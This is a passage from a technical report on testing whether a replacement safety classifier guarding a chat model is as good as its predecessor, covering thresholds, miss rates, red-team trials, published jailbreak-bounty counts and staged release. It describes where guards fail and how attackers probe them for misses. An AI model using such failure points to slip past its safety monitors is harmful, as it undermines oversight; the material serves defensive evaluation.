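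Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the miss rate. When Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, average false-alarm rates returned to within 2% of the target in all nine tests where they tried it. But on a second dataset, the probe for Mistral 7B then caught 62.6% of harmful prompts, down from 71.3% before the update, although its AUC had fallen by only 0.004.

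A re-matched threshold is also only as accurate as the number of harmless prompts above it allows. With 20,000 harmless prompts and a target of 0.1%, that number is about 20. Its standard deviation is √20 ≈ 4.5, a relative error of about 22%, so the true false-alarm rate could easily lie anywhere between 0.06% and 0.15%. For a target rate *p* and a relative error of at most *r* with 95% confidence, Berlin gives the approximate sample size as

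*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*).

Keeping a false-alarm rate within a quarter of a 0.1% target takes 64,000 harmless prompts, and keeping it within a tenth takes 400,000. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas, uses a simpler rule and sets a threshold only where the expected number of false alarms in the calibration data is at least 25. Even a 5% target can be hard to hit with little data. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false alarms on 20 random splits of the data gave rates between 2.4% and 8.6%.

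The operator must not re-match the threshold using the harmless prompts in the final test. In the running example, the predecessor flags 200 of those 20,000 prompts. If the operator chose a threshold that made the successor flag 200 of them too, the observed difference in flag rates would be zero, and the successor would pass no matter how inaccurate the match was.

Suppose the operator uses another 20,000 harmless prompts instead, and the guards disagree on 0.6% of them. Matching the predecessor's count on those prompts leaves a standard error of about 0.055 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for matching a nominal 1%. The final test remains valid because it applies to whatever threshold the operator froze. But matching error gives a good successor about an 8% chance of failing the 0.2-point margin, up from about 2% without it.

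An operator that has promised a maximum false-alarm rate needs a stricter threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose observed false-alarm rate is within the target, and found that the true rate exceeded the target about half the time. They instead allow fewer false alarms in the calibration data, which means the classifier misses more harmful prompts. If a threshold flags *m* of *n* harmless prompts, the chance that its true rate exceeds *p* is at most the probability that a binomial variable with *n* trials and success probability *p* is *m* or less. With 20,000 prompts and a limit of 0.1%, keeping that chance below 5% means flagging at most 12 prompts, even though 20 would be within the limit.

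Raw traffic also contains some harmful prompts. In the example, 20,000 unlabelled prompts would include about 20 harmful ones, as many as would score above a 0.1% threshold. Most of them would score high and push the threshold up. The operator can avoid this by labelling only the few hundred highest-scoring prompts and removing the harmful ones.

Re-matching the threshold barely works if a guard's scores cluster at a few values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. An operator that switches to such a guard loses most of the ability to adjust how strict the guard is.

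### Why equal AUC is not enough

The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-alarm rate contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. If one guard catches an average of 80% of harmful prompts in that range and another catches 40%, the difference adds only 0.004 to the first guard's AUC. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that would block more than 1% of harmless prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detectors that separated attacks from ordinary prompts reasonably well overall but performed poorly at low false-alarm rates.

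A better method is to compare miss rates at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a particle-physics study, sets each detector's threshold so that it flags exactly 1% of the clean test data. This works for ranking candidates during development, but not for the final test of false alarms.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared guards at a 1% false-alarm rate on 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The harmful prompts were 647 requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. A chat model answered 344 of these requests in one wording but refused them in a blunter one. The last three columns show how many of these 344 each guard missed in a wording the chat model answered.

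| Guard | AUC, indirect wording | Miss rate at 1%, indirect wording | Got through at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 85% | 338 | 321 | 294 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 60% | 344 | 245 | 103 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 46% | 298 | 177 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 41% | 323 | 162 | 108 |

The AUC would have misled an operator here. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have nearly the same AUC, but their miss rates differ by 19 points. WildGuard has by far the highest AUC and still misses more than gpt-oss-safeguard. The order also depends on the false-alarm rate, since WildGuard lets fewer requests through at 0.1% and 5% but more at 1%. (At the 5% setting, gpt-oss-safeguard actually flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts.)

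gpt-oss-safeguard's lead at 1% is not secure. Its threshold is within a hundred-millionth of the maximum score, where numerical noise can change some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs.

An operator that expects to adjust its threshold can compare guards over a range. The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between two false-alarm rates, and dividing it by the width of the range gives the average catch rate. With straight lines joining the points in Karne's data, WildGuard misses an average of 66% of the 344 requests at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 1%, and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 69%. WildGuard therefore has the larger partial area, although gpt-oss-safeguard misses fewer requests at 1%. An operator that has settled on a threshold should therefore base approval on the miss rate at that threshold.

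Small errors in matching false-alarm rates can cause large errors in the miss rate, because the ROC curve is often steep at low false-alarm rates. As Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the share of the 344 harmful requests that it lets through falls from 88% to 48%, or about 2.7 points for every 0.1 points of false alarms. Karne's 1% threshold rests on 100 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.1 points. That error alone makes the share let through uncertain by nearly three points. Karne's intervals come from resampling the harmful requests, so they presumably omit this error. The operator can include it by also resampling the harmless prompts and re-matching both guards each time.

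Karne also found that, when requests were worded indirectly, the guards caught a larger share of those the chat model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. A miss does little harm if the chat model refuses anyway, so the operator should compare miss rates separately on the harmful prompts that its own chat model answers.

### A match on one source may fail on another

The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Guards with equal false-alarm rates on WildChat therefore differed by a factor of nearly two on LMSYS. When Karne re-matched the thresholds to 1% on LMSYS, they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, and the guards missed more harmful requests. Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245. WildGuard, which missed 258, now did better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 270.

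An operator should re-match the guard's threshold on a recent sample of its own traffic and check the false-alarm rate separately for each large source, such as a mobile app or a business customer. A guard matched to a 1% false-alarm rate on WildChat could flag 2.3% of harmless prompts overall if half the traffic resembled WildChat and half resembled LMSYS.

### Rare and severe categories

For requests about biological weapons, a few new misses may matter more than hundreds elsewhere. The operator may hope to see none at all in the test, but how much that proves depends on the number of prompts. If the true rate of new misses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound,

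*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 100 prompts produce no new misses, the rate of new misses could therefore still be 3%. Bounding it at 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts with no new misses. For a service that receives five pathogen requests a day, the earlier limit of one additional miss a year requires about 5,500. As before, a bound on new misses also bounds the increase in the miss rate.

A good successor can easily fail such a strict test. If it adds new misses on 0.03% of prompts, well within a 0.1% limit, it has only a 41% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without one. The operator can choose to allow one new miss, but has to do so before the test. This raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the required sample to about 4,740 prompts.

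The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, thresholds chosen for two models raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each model. By the formula, the true rates should have been below 1.6%. On new legitimate tasks with different request templates and source formats, the guardrails flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. A set of pathogen prompts has the same limitation if real requests take forms it doesn't include, and attackers will look for such forms.

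### Large score changes on single inputs

Porting a classifier may leave nearly every score unchanged but alter a few by a large amount. The average change would hide these few, and a normal distribution would be a poor model of the changes. A distribution-free tolerance limit needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

The operator runs both guards on 299 randomly chosen prompts and records the largest absolute change in score, *M*. It can then state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of all such prompts change by no more than *M*. As in Kaur's calculation, this works because the chance that 299 random prompts all avoid the 1% with the largest changes is just under 5%. To cover 99.9% of prompts, the operator needs a sample of 2,995. It can also use the second-largest change, so that one odd result doesn't decide the outcome, but covering 99% then takes 473 prompts.

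The earlier bound on a port's disagreement rate needs only a small addition. If at most 1% of prompts change by more than *M*, then

disagreement rate ≤ share of prompts scoring within *M* of the threshold + 1%.

With the score distribution assumed earlier and an *M* of 0.01, the bound is 0.4% + 1% = 1.4%. With 2,995 prompts and the same *M*, the bound falls to 0.5%.

A tolerance limit does not restrict how much scores can change on the remaining prompts. A bug that cuts off long inputs, for example, might affect one prompt in 500 and would probably not appear in a sample of 299. The operator should therefore test very long prompts, unusual scripts and other likely sources of error as separate groups.

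### Extreme quantiles

Suppose an operator wants a false-alarm rate of 0.001% but has only 20,000 harmless prompts. The expected number of prompts above the right threshold is 0.2, so the data cannot locate it directly. Extreme-value models estimate it by extending the upper tail of the scores. The usual model assumes that above some high level *u*, the chance of exceeding *u* by more than *y* is

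P(score > *u* + *y*) = P(score > *u*) × (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. As ξ approaches 0, the last factor becomes e^(−*y*/β).

The model assumes that prompts are independent draws from stable traffic, that scores above *u* follow this formula closely, and that scores beyond the highest one observed would follow it too. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a guard. Harmless traffic mixes different types of prompts, and a rare type, such as a toxicologist's questions, may form a cluster of high scores that the sample missed. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 can also pile up near 1, so the operator should first convert them to log-odds.

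Even if the model is right, the estimated threshold may be imprecise. If *u* is the level that 1% of the 20,000 prompts exceed, the operator fits the model to only 200 scores. With β near 1 and ξ near 0, the best estimate of the 0.001% threshold is 6.9 units above *u*, but values from about 5 to 10 fit almost as well. If the true value of ξ is 0, a threshold 5 units above *u* gives nearly seven times as many false alarms as intended.

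Berlin also extends the calibration map beyond the observed scores but warns that the added points are not new statistical evidence. Locating a 0.001% threshold to within half its value takes 1.6 million harmless inputs, according to Berlin's formula. The service in the example receives that many in two days and needs labels only for the highest-scoring ones, so collecting more data is usually better than fitting a model. Harmful prompts are too scarce for this approach. Attackers also choose them deliberately, which violates the assumption of random draws.

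### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Tong and colleagues' stricter threshold guarantees a maximum false-alarm rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that can do this for any error rate, including the miss rate. Let *R* be the true error rate at the chosen threshold. The method ensures that

P(*R* ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. To limit the miss rate, an operator would proceed as follows:

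1. List the possible thresholds from lowest to highest before seeing the data. The lowest comes first because it flags the most and is the most likely to meet the limit.
2. For each threshold, test the hypothesis that the true miss rate exceeds α. The *p*-value is the probability that a binomial variable with *n* trials and success probability α is no larger than the observed number of misses.
3. Go through the list as long as the *p*-value is at most δ, and stop at the first failure.
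4. Deploy any threshold that passed, usually the highest, since it causes the fewest false alarms.

With 4,000 harmful prompts, a 10% limit and a δ of 5%, a threshold passes if it leaves at most 368 misses, which is exactly how many the successor has in the running example. The method can also enforce limits on misses and false alarms together, but then it may find no acceptable threshold.

Conformal risk control, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee. For the miss rate, it chooses the highest threshold at which

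(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

This allows 399 misses in the example. The miss rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit only on average over possible calibration sets, so the one threshold that an operator deploys may well have a higher miss rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports average miss rates at or just below their targets in all 18 settings, but individual results varied with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. An operator approving a single guard should normally prefer Learn then Test.

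Neither guarantee shows that a successor behaves like its predecessor. If the predecessor missed 2% of harmful prompts, a successor that missed 9%, more than four times as many, could still meet a 10% limit. If the predecessor missed 12%, a successor that missed 11% would fail despite being an improvement. An absolute guarantee also depends more than a comparison does on how hard the test prompts are. Harder prompts raise both guards' miss rates, and only a comparison between the guards cancels part of that increase.

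Learn then Test can also give a relative guarantee if the operator tests differences between the guards instead of the successor's error rate. Zhang and colleagues use it this way, and their procedures for several candidates also work when the candidates are thresholds for one guard. The operator orders the thresholds using development data, starting with the re-matched one, then runs the fixed-order test described earlier on new prompts, requiring non-inferiority on both misses and false alarms.

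## Inputs chosen by an adversary

The tests described so far assume that future prompts will resemble a random sample of past ones. An attacker instead searches for prompts that the guard misses, learns from each failed attempt, and can reuse or share whatever works.

Suppose a successor adds no new misses on 2,995 prompts about dangerous pathogens. By the earlier calculation, its true rate of new misses could still be 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have a 63% chance of finding a new miss, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer tries. One success may be enough, because the attacker can send the same prompt again.

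### How far disagreement can grow

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of prompt *x* in the tested distribution and *Q*(*x*) its probability in some other distribution. Suppose that no prompt is more than *w* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*. Let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the two guards disagree on *x* and 0 if they agree. Then

disagreement under *Q* = Σ *Q*(*x*)*A*(*x*) ≤ *w* × Σ *P*(*x*)*A*(*x*) = *w*ρ.

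The disagreement rate cannot exceed 100%, so the limit is the smaller of *w*ρ and 1. In the running example, ρ is 4% on harmful prompts. An adversary who sends only the prompts on which the guards disagree makes each of those prompts 25 times as likely and raises the disagreement rate to 100%.

An attacker gains only from the new misses, which make up 2.2% of the harmful prompts (88 of 4,000). By the same argument, the miss rate can rise by at most 2.2*w* percentage points, or 22 points if *w* is 10. If the rate of new misses is instead at its upper 95% limit of 2.6%, the maximum rise is 26 points for the same *w*. The net increase of 0.4 points doesn't affect this bound, because an attacker can avoid the prompts that only the successor catches.

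Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate a model's worst average loss over all groups that make up at least a share α of the data. With α = 1/*w* and disagreement as the loss, this gives the limit above. They also define a "certificate of robustness", the smallest α at which the worst average is still acceptable. An operator that tolerates up to 20% disagreement would get α = 4%/20% = 20%. Disagreement is then acceptable in every group that contains at least a fifth of the tested prompts, even if nobody defined that group as a slice.

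For most groups, the limit is higher than the actual disagreement rate. Swahili prompts were 5% of the example's test set, so *w* is 20 and the limit is 80%, but the guards disagreed on only 10% of them. The method can be restricted to groups defined by chosen attributes, such as prompt length, which gives a milder worst case, but attackers can choose individual prompts.

The *w*ρ limit is useful when the mix of traffic changes. If fraud grows from 10% to 50% of harmful prompts and the mix within each category stays the same, *w* is 5 and disagreement stays below 20%. The limit does not help with a new kind of attack. A prompt that had no chance of appearing in the test has an infinite *w*, and one that could have appeared may have been so unlikely that *w* is in the billions. The limit would then give protection only if ρ were exactly zero, which a sample cannot prove.

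### Past attacks as slices

An operator can at least check that the successor still blocks known attacks. The operator should group the collected attack prompts by family, meaning all the prompts that use the same method.

Suppose the collection has 40 families with 20 prompts each, and the successor adds ten new misses in each of two families and none elsewhere. The miss rate over all 800 prompts rises by 2.5 points. If the prompts were independent, the upper 95% limit would be 3.4 points. With families as the sampling unit, as in the earlier formula for clustered prompts, the limit is 5.4 points.

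Neither limit describes the danger well, because attackers will use the two families that work. A better test treats each family as a slice and requires the successor to pass in all of them. This test needs no correction for the number of families. The margin for a single family can be fairly wide, since the aim is to detect attacks that have started to work again. If 29 randomly chosen prompts from a family produce no new misses, the rate of new misses in that family is below 10% with 95% confidence.

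Testing more prompts from the same families doesn't show how the successor handles other families. If the successor shows no new weakness in any of 40 randomly chosen families, up to 7% of the families in the population they were drawn from could still contain one. The 7% figure doesn't cover families that nobody has invented yet, because they aren't in that population.

A successor trained on the collection will look better than it is, even when tested on held-out prompts, because it will have been trained on others from the same families. Cunningham and colleagues instead split their data by person, with a fixed test set of about 7,000 human red-teaming exchanges, all from testers whose work was never in the training data. Two testers can still discover the same method, so an operator should also check for families shared between the training and test sets.

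Choices made after training can leak information too. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. This favours the combinations over single classifiers, though probably not by much in the pairs with a probe, since they found that equal weights were close to optimal for those pairs. They also warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular human red-teaming.

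The comparison also depends on how the attacks were developed. If testers built the whole collection from inputs that beat the predecessor, a successor will look stronger just because it is different. If the developer then patched the predecessor against those same attacks, the comparison is biased in the predecessor's favor. Testing on a fixed collection can therefore show that an old weakness has returned, but it cannot establish that the successor is as hard to attack as its predecessor.

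### An equal-effort trial

To compare how hard two guards are to attack, the operator needs people to attack both of them afresh. A fair trial would work as follows:

1. Assign testers at random, half to the predecessor and half to the successor, without telling them which guard they face.
2. Put both guards in front of the same chat model, with the thresholds and software they would have in production. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can let attacks through even when the classifier is sound.
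3. Give all testers the same target questions, hours, query limits and pay. Their access should match what real attackers have, including a copy of the guard if its weights are public.
4. Define success in advance, and use graders who do not know which guard a tester faced.
5. Count each tester once, as a success or a failure.

The last step matters because one tester may send thousands of related queries, which are no more independent than near-duplicate prompts.

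Suppose 40 testers take part and six of the 20 in each group succeed. The observed difference is zero, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) ≈ 14.5 percentage points.

The upper 95% limit is 1.645 × 14.5 ≈ 24 points, so the trial cannot rule out that 54% of testers would defeat the successor, compared with 30% for its predecessor. The table, which assumes a 30% success rate against both guards, shows how slowly this limit improves. Its last column gives the margin that an equally robust successor would have an 80% chance of meeting.

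| Testers in total | Upper limit if no difference appears | Margin with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 points | 36 points |
| 180 | 11 points | 17 points |
| 520 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 2,080 | 3 points | 5 points |

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack Anthropic's first system of this kind, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Under the table's assumptions, splitting 183 testers between two guards could only support a margin of about 17 percentage points. If just 5% of testers succeeded, about 120 testers would be enough for a ten-point margin, but that margin would allow the success rate to triple from 5% to 15%.

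The operator can also compare the time to first success. Testers who run out of time still count, as not having succeeded by then. The usual measure is the hazard ratio, which is the success rate among testers still trying against the successor divided by the same rate for the predecessor. With equal groups, the standard error of its logarithm is roughly 2/√*E*, where *E* is the total number of successes. For the 12 successes above and an observed ratio of 1, the 90% interval runs from 0.39 to 2.6. Ruling out a doubling with 80% power requires about 52 successes, or about 170 testers if 30% succeed.

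This analysis needs accurate testing times. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their testers spent 4,720 hours in total, but the 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417. An operator should set the number of testing hours in advance and log them.

When the trial is over, the operator should run every successful attack against the other guard. An attack that defeats the successor but not the predecessor is a new weakness, and the operator can fix it before release even if the trial's overall result is inconclusive. The operator has to do this with attacks from both groups, or the comparison will have the same bias as a collection developed against one guard.

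### Anthropic's successive classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues report red-teaming results for four successive systems. The last-generation system checks prompts and responses separately, while the exchange classifier checks each response together with its prompt. The other two use a low-compute first stage to select which exchanges a larger classifier examines. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The intervals below are calculated from the counts, assuming that discoveries are independent.

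| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the new production system as "even more robust" than the old one. The counts support this only weakly. If the production system had the same vulnerability rate as the last generation, a split at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The upper 95% limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old is about 1.5, so the production system's rate could still be 50% higher. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, though more for the general approach than for the production system. Together they had 8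 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which would be surprisingly low at the old rate (*p* ≈ 0.045).

The production system had its lower rate while also refusing less production traffic than the last generation (0.050% compared with 0.073%).

Effort also varied between systems, so Cunningham and colleagues report rates per query. They do not describe assigning testers at random. The chat model behind the guard changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the switch to Opus 4 matters little, since the classifier mostly determines how robust the whole system is. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounties.

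The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. For the last two systems, queries no longer used up testers' credits. If testers therefore sent more queries per idea, the rate per query would fall without any gain in robustness. The total also includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the count for a guard that refuses less may leave out some genuine testers.

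Discovery times rank the systems less clearly. The two-stage system had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities per query as the exchange classifier, but testers needed less time on average to find them. The production system's single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues report as the longest minimum time of the four systems. But a minimum over one discovery will usually be longer than a minimum over 13, even if the two systems are equally hard to attack.

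The results also depend on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme found universal attacks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. It tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, including inputs that an attacker would choose. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describe two such statements about a pair of networks:

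- ε-equivalence means that their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the region.
- Top-1 equivalence means that they give the highest score to the same class for every input in the region.

If a guard has two classes, harmful and harmless, and flags an input when the harmful class scores higher, top-1 equivalence means that the old and new guards give identical verdicts. ε-equivalence is like the earlier tolerance limit for a port's scores, but it allows no exceptions.

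A typical verifier starts with a region of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a shape that contains every value the two networks could produce. If the largest possible difference in that shape is small enough, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier can split the region and try again on each part. The shapes are larger than the true sets of values, and the excess tends to grow with each layer. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always rule one out in a reasonable time.

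*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) builds such proofs into quantization. Its program searches for the fewest bits per layer that preserve the network's answers, and a verifier then looks for an input on which the original and quantized networks differ. If the verifier finds one, the program adds that input to its constraints and searches again. It succeeded on aircraft-collision networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. On two networks for handwritten digits, with at most 35 units each, it succeeded when up to ten pixels could vary but ran out of time when all 784 could.

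These proofs cover only small regions around selected inputs. One quantized network that identifies iris species passed verification because its answers matched the original network's near three selected flowers, one for each species. Some of its answers differed elsewhere, and its accuracy was 83%, compared with 93% before quantization.

By 2026, researchers could handle larger networks, but only with narrow claims. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares an image classifier with pruned copies of itself. The classifier has five layers of 2,048 neurons, or roughly 23 million weights. Both SimCert and an older worst-case method used for comparison produce certificates at this size, but only 30 randomly chosen pixels may vary. SimCert's certificate covers 99.99% of the inputs this allows, so an attacker could still look for the other 0.01%.

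The proofs quickly become uninformative as the region widens. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) tests three methods on aircraft-collision networks with six layers of 50 neurons. The narrowest average interval proved to contain the quantization error was 1.4 wide when each input could vary by about 0.012, and 435 wide when each could vary by about 0.1.

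None of these results covers a language-model guard. Some verifiers already accept transformers, the type of network behind language models. One of them won the competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but the paper still calls neural network verification "an open problem". Size is one obstacle, since most open guards have billions of parameters. Another is that their inputs are text, and a region of slightly altered numbers around one prompt does not correspond to the ways of rewording it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

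The statement would also be false for most replacements. Teuber and colleagues call top-1 equivalence over large parts of the input space "typically impossible" to prove, because pruning changes a network's behaviour. Quantization also changes some verdicts, and a single changed verdict makes the statement false. Teuber and colleagues propose requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. For a guard, this would mean that the successor flags every prompt its predecessor flagged with at least 99% confidence. This requirement would not cover borderline prompts, but it is closer to what an operator wants.

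*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that rounding in deployed networks can invalidate a proof, because current verification tools assume exact real numbers. It also shows that, for the standard type of property, accounting for rounding does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

A linear probe is one kind of guard for which a proof is feasible. Its score is a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations. If an operator quantizes only the probe, the score changes by at most

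‖Δ*W*‖ × ‖ψ‖,

where ‖Δ*W*‖ is the length of the change in the weights and ‖ψ‖ is the length of the list of activations. If the model's design caps ‖ψ‖ at 100 and ‖Δ*W*‖ is 0.001, no prompt can move the score by more than 0.1, whoever wrote it. The proof no longer applies if the chat model underneath changes too.

### What a certificate may say about attackers

For most guards, a certificate can report only what the operator tested. In the examples above, it could state that:

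- if the mix of harmful prompts changes so that none becomes more than five times as likely, the guards will disagree on at most 23% of them, using the upper 95% limit on ρ of 4.5%;
- the successor had new misses in two of 40 known attack families, none of which appeared in its training data;
- six of 20 testers defeated each guard in the allotted hours, and the success rate against the successor could be up to 24 points higher.

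A report on the comparison should give the dates of the tests and describe the testers' skills, tools and access. It should not call the replacement "as robust as" its predecessor, because even the trial cannot rule out a large difference. It also should not make claims about attackers with more time or better tools than the testers had.

Because attackers do not choose inputs at random, sampling statistics cannot support a claim that no successful attack exists. They can still be used in the equal-effort trial, which assigns testers at random and lets each tester search in any way. The trial's weaknesses are its small size and the possibility that real attackers are more skilled than the testers.

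Ordinary miss rates also affect how much work an attack takes. Suppose a service suspends an account after 20 flagged prompts. Someone who submits pathogen prompts blindly has a 2% chance of getting one through before the suspension if the guard misses 0.1% of them, and an 18% chance if it misses 1%. This protection is much weaker against people who can open many accounts, and it disappears if they can download the guard and search on their own computers.

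## Releasing in stages and replacing again

Testing on stored prompts cannot show how a successor will perform under production load or what attackers will try against it. An operator can limit the damage from unexpected problems by releasing the successor in stages and keeping the predecessor ready to take over again.

### From shadow to full release

The successor first runs in shadow, scoring live traffic while only the predecessor's verdicts take effect. One day of this can nearly settle the false-alarm test without any labels. At the example's rates, out of about a million prompts a day, the successor flags 996 more than its predecessor, an increase of 0.10 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.008. Harmful prompts make up 40 of the 6,040 disagreements, so they can shift this figure by at most 0.004 points. The upper limit is about 0.11 points, well inside the 0.2-point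 margin. The real standard error is somewhat larger because users send similar prompts repeatedly. Shadow running provides little information about the miss rate, which still has to be measured on the enriched test set.

It also cannot show how people react to the successor, because users rephrase blocked prompts and attackers learn from refusals only when the guard's decisions take effect. The operator therefore gives the successor a small share of traffic, such as 5%. That share contains about 50 harmful prompts a day, so a successor whose miss rate is one point higher lets through one extra harmful prompt every two days. That difference is too small to measure, but this stage can expose timeouts, faulty connections to other software and unexpected complaints.

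The operator should assign each account to one guard. If it assigned each message at random instead, an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the guard that misses it. In the example, 440 of the 4,000 harmful prompts (11.0%) get past at least one guard, which is more than either guard misses alone.

The logs also need to record which guard decided each case. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of patients in a medical trial switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the risk of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same problem arises when a service silently sends requests to the old guard because the new one timed out.

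Before full release, the operator should write down the conditions for switching back to the predecessor. The predecessor should stay loaded after release until the operator is confident in the successor. Checking often whether a release may proceed can make a bad successor more likely to pass. Checking often for reasons to stop the release does not carry this risk.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

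If the operator repeats an ordinary 5% test at ten equally spaced points as data accumulate, and approves the successor the first time it passes, a successor that is worse by exactly the margin is approved about 17% of the time. If the testing continues without limit, that successor eventually passes by chance.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives an example from software that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. An AI agent proposed checking the results every day of a 14-day experiment. Daily checking raised the rate of false launches from a target of 5% to 17%.

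An anytime-valid test avoids this by keeping a running product, called an e-value. For each labelled harmful prompt, let *x* be 1 for a new miss, −1 for a new catch and 0 if the guards agree. With a margin of δ, the e-value after *n* prompts is

*E*ₙ = [1 + λ(δ − *x*₁)] × [1 + λ(δ − *x*₂)] × … × [1 + λ(δ − *x*ₙ)].

The operator chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1/(1 − δ), before seeing the prompt. If the successor is worse by δ or more, each factor averages at most 1, so the probability that their product, the e-value, ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore check the e-value after every prompt and approve the successor as soon as it reaches 20.

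With a one-point margin and a λ of 0.25, each agreement multiplies the e-value by 1.0025, each new miss by 0.7525 and each new catch by 1.2525. The 4,000 harmful prompts in the example give

1.0025³⁸⁴⁰ × 0.7525⁸⁸ × 1.2525⁷² ≈ 2.2.

This is far below 20, although the same data passed the ordinary test with a *p*-value of 0.029. Even the best λ for these counts, about 0.15, gives only 6.

A confidence sequence turns the e-value into an interval that is valid at every look. The operator repeats the calculation for every possible δ and rules out any value for which the product has ever reached 20. With λ at 0.25, the 4,000 prompts give an upper limit of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.92 from the ordinary test.

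The extra protection requires more data. If the guards disagree on 4% of harmful prompts and the miss rate has not changed, the ordinary test needs 2,470 prompts for 80% power. The anytime-valid test needs roughly 3,600, though an operator who continues until the successor passes will need only about 2,500 on average. An operator who can commit to checking the results on a few set dates can use less data. With five equally spaced looks, for example, it is enough to use 2.12 standard errors at each look instead of 1.645.

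For a port that should change no verdicts, the e-value needs no more agreements than the zero-failure calculation. With the largest permitted λ, it reaches 20 after 299 agreements in a row, which is also how many the zero-failure calculation requires. But with this λ, a single new miss sets the e-value to zero permanently, so it suits only an operator who would reject the port for one new miss.

### Monitoring without labels

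Once the successor is in charge, the operator no longer has fresh labels, and the traffic may drift away from the test set. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, developed a non-inferiority test for this situation. It compares a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data with its accuracy on the original test set:

1. On separate labelled data, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether a verdict is correct. Its inputs are 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest class probability and how evenly it spreads probability over the classes.
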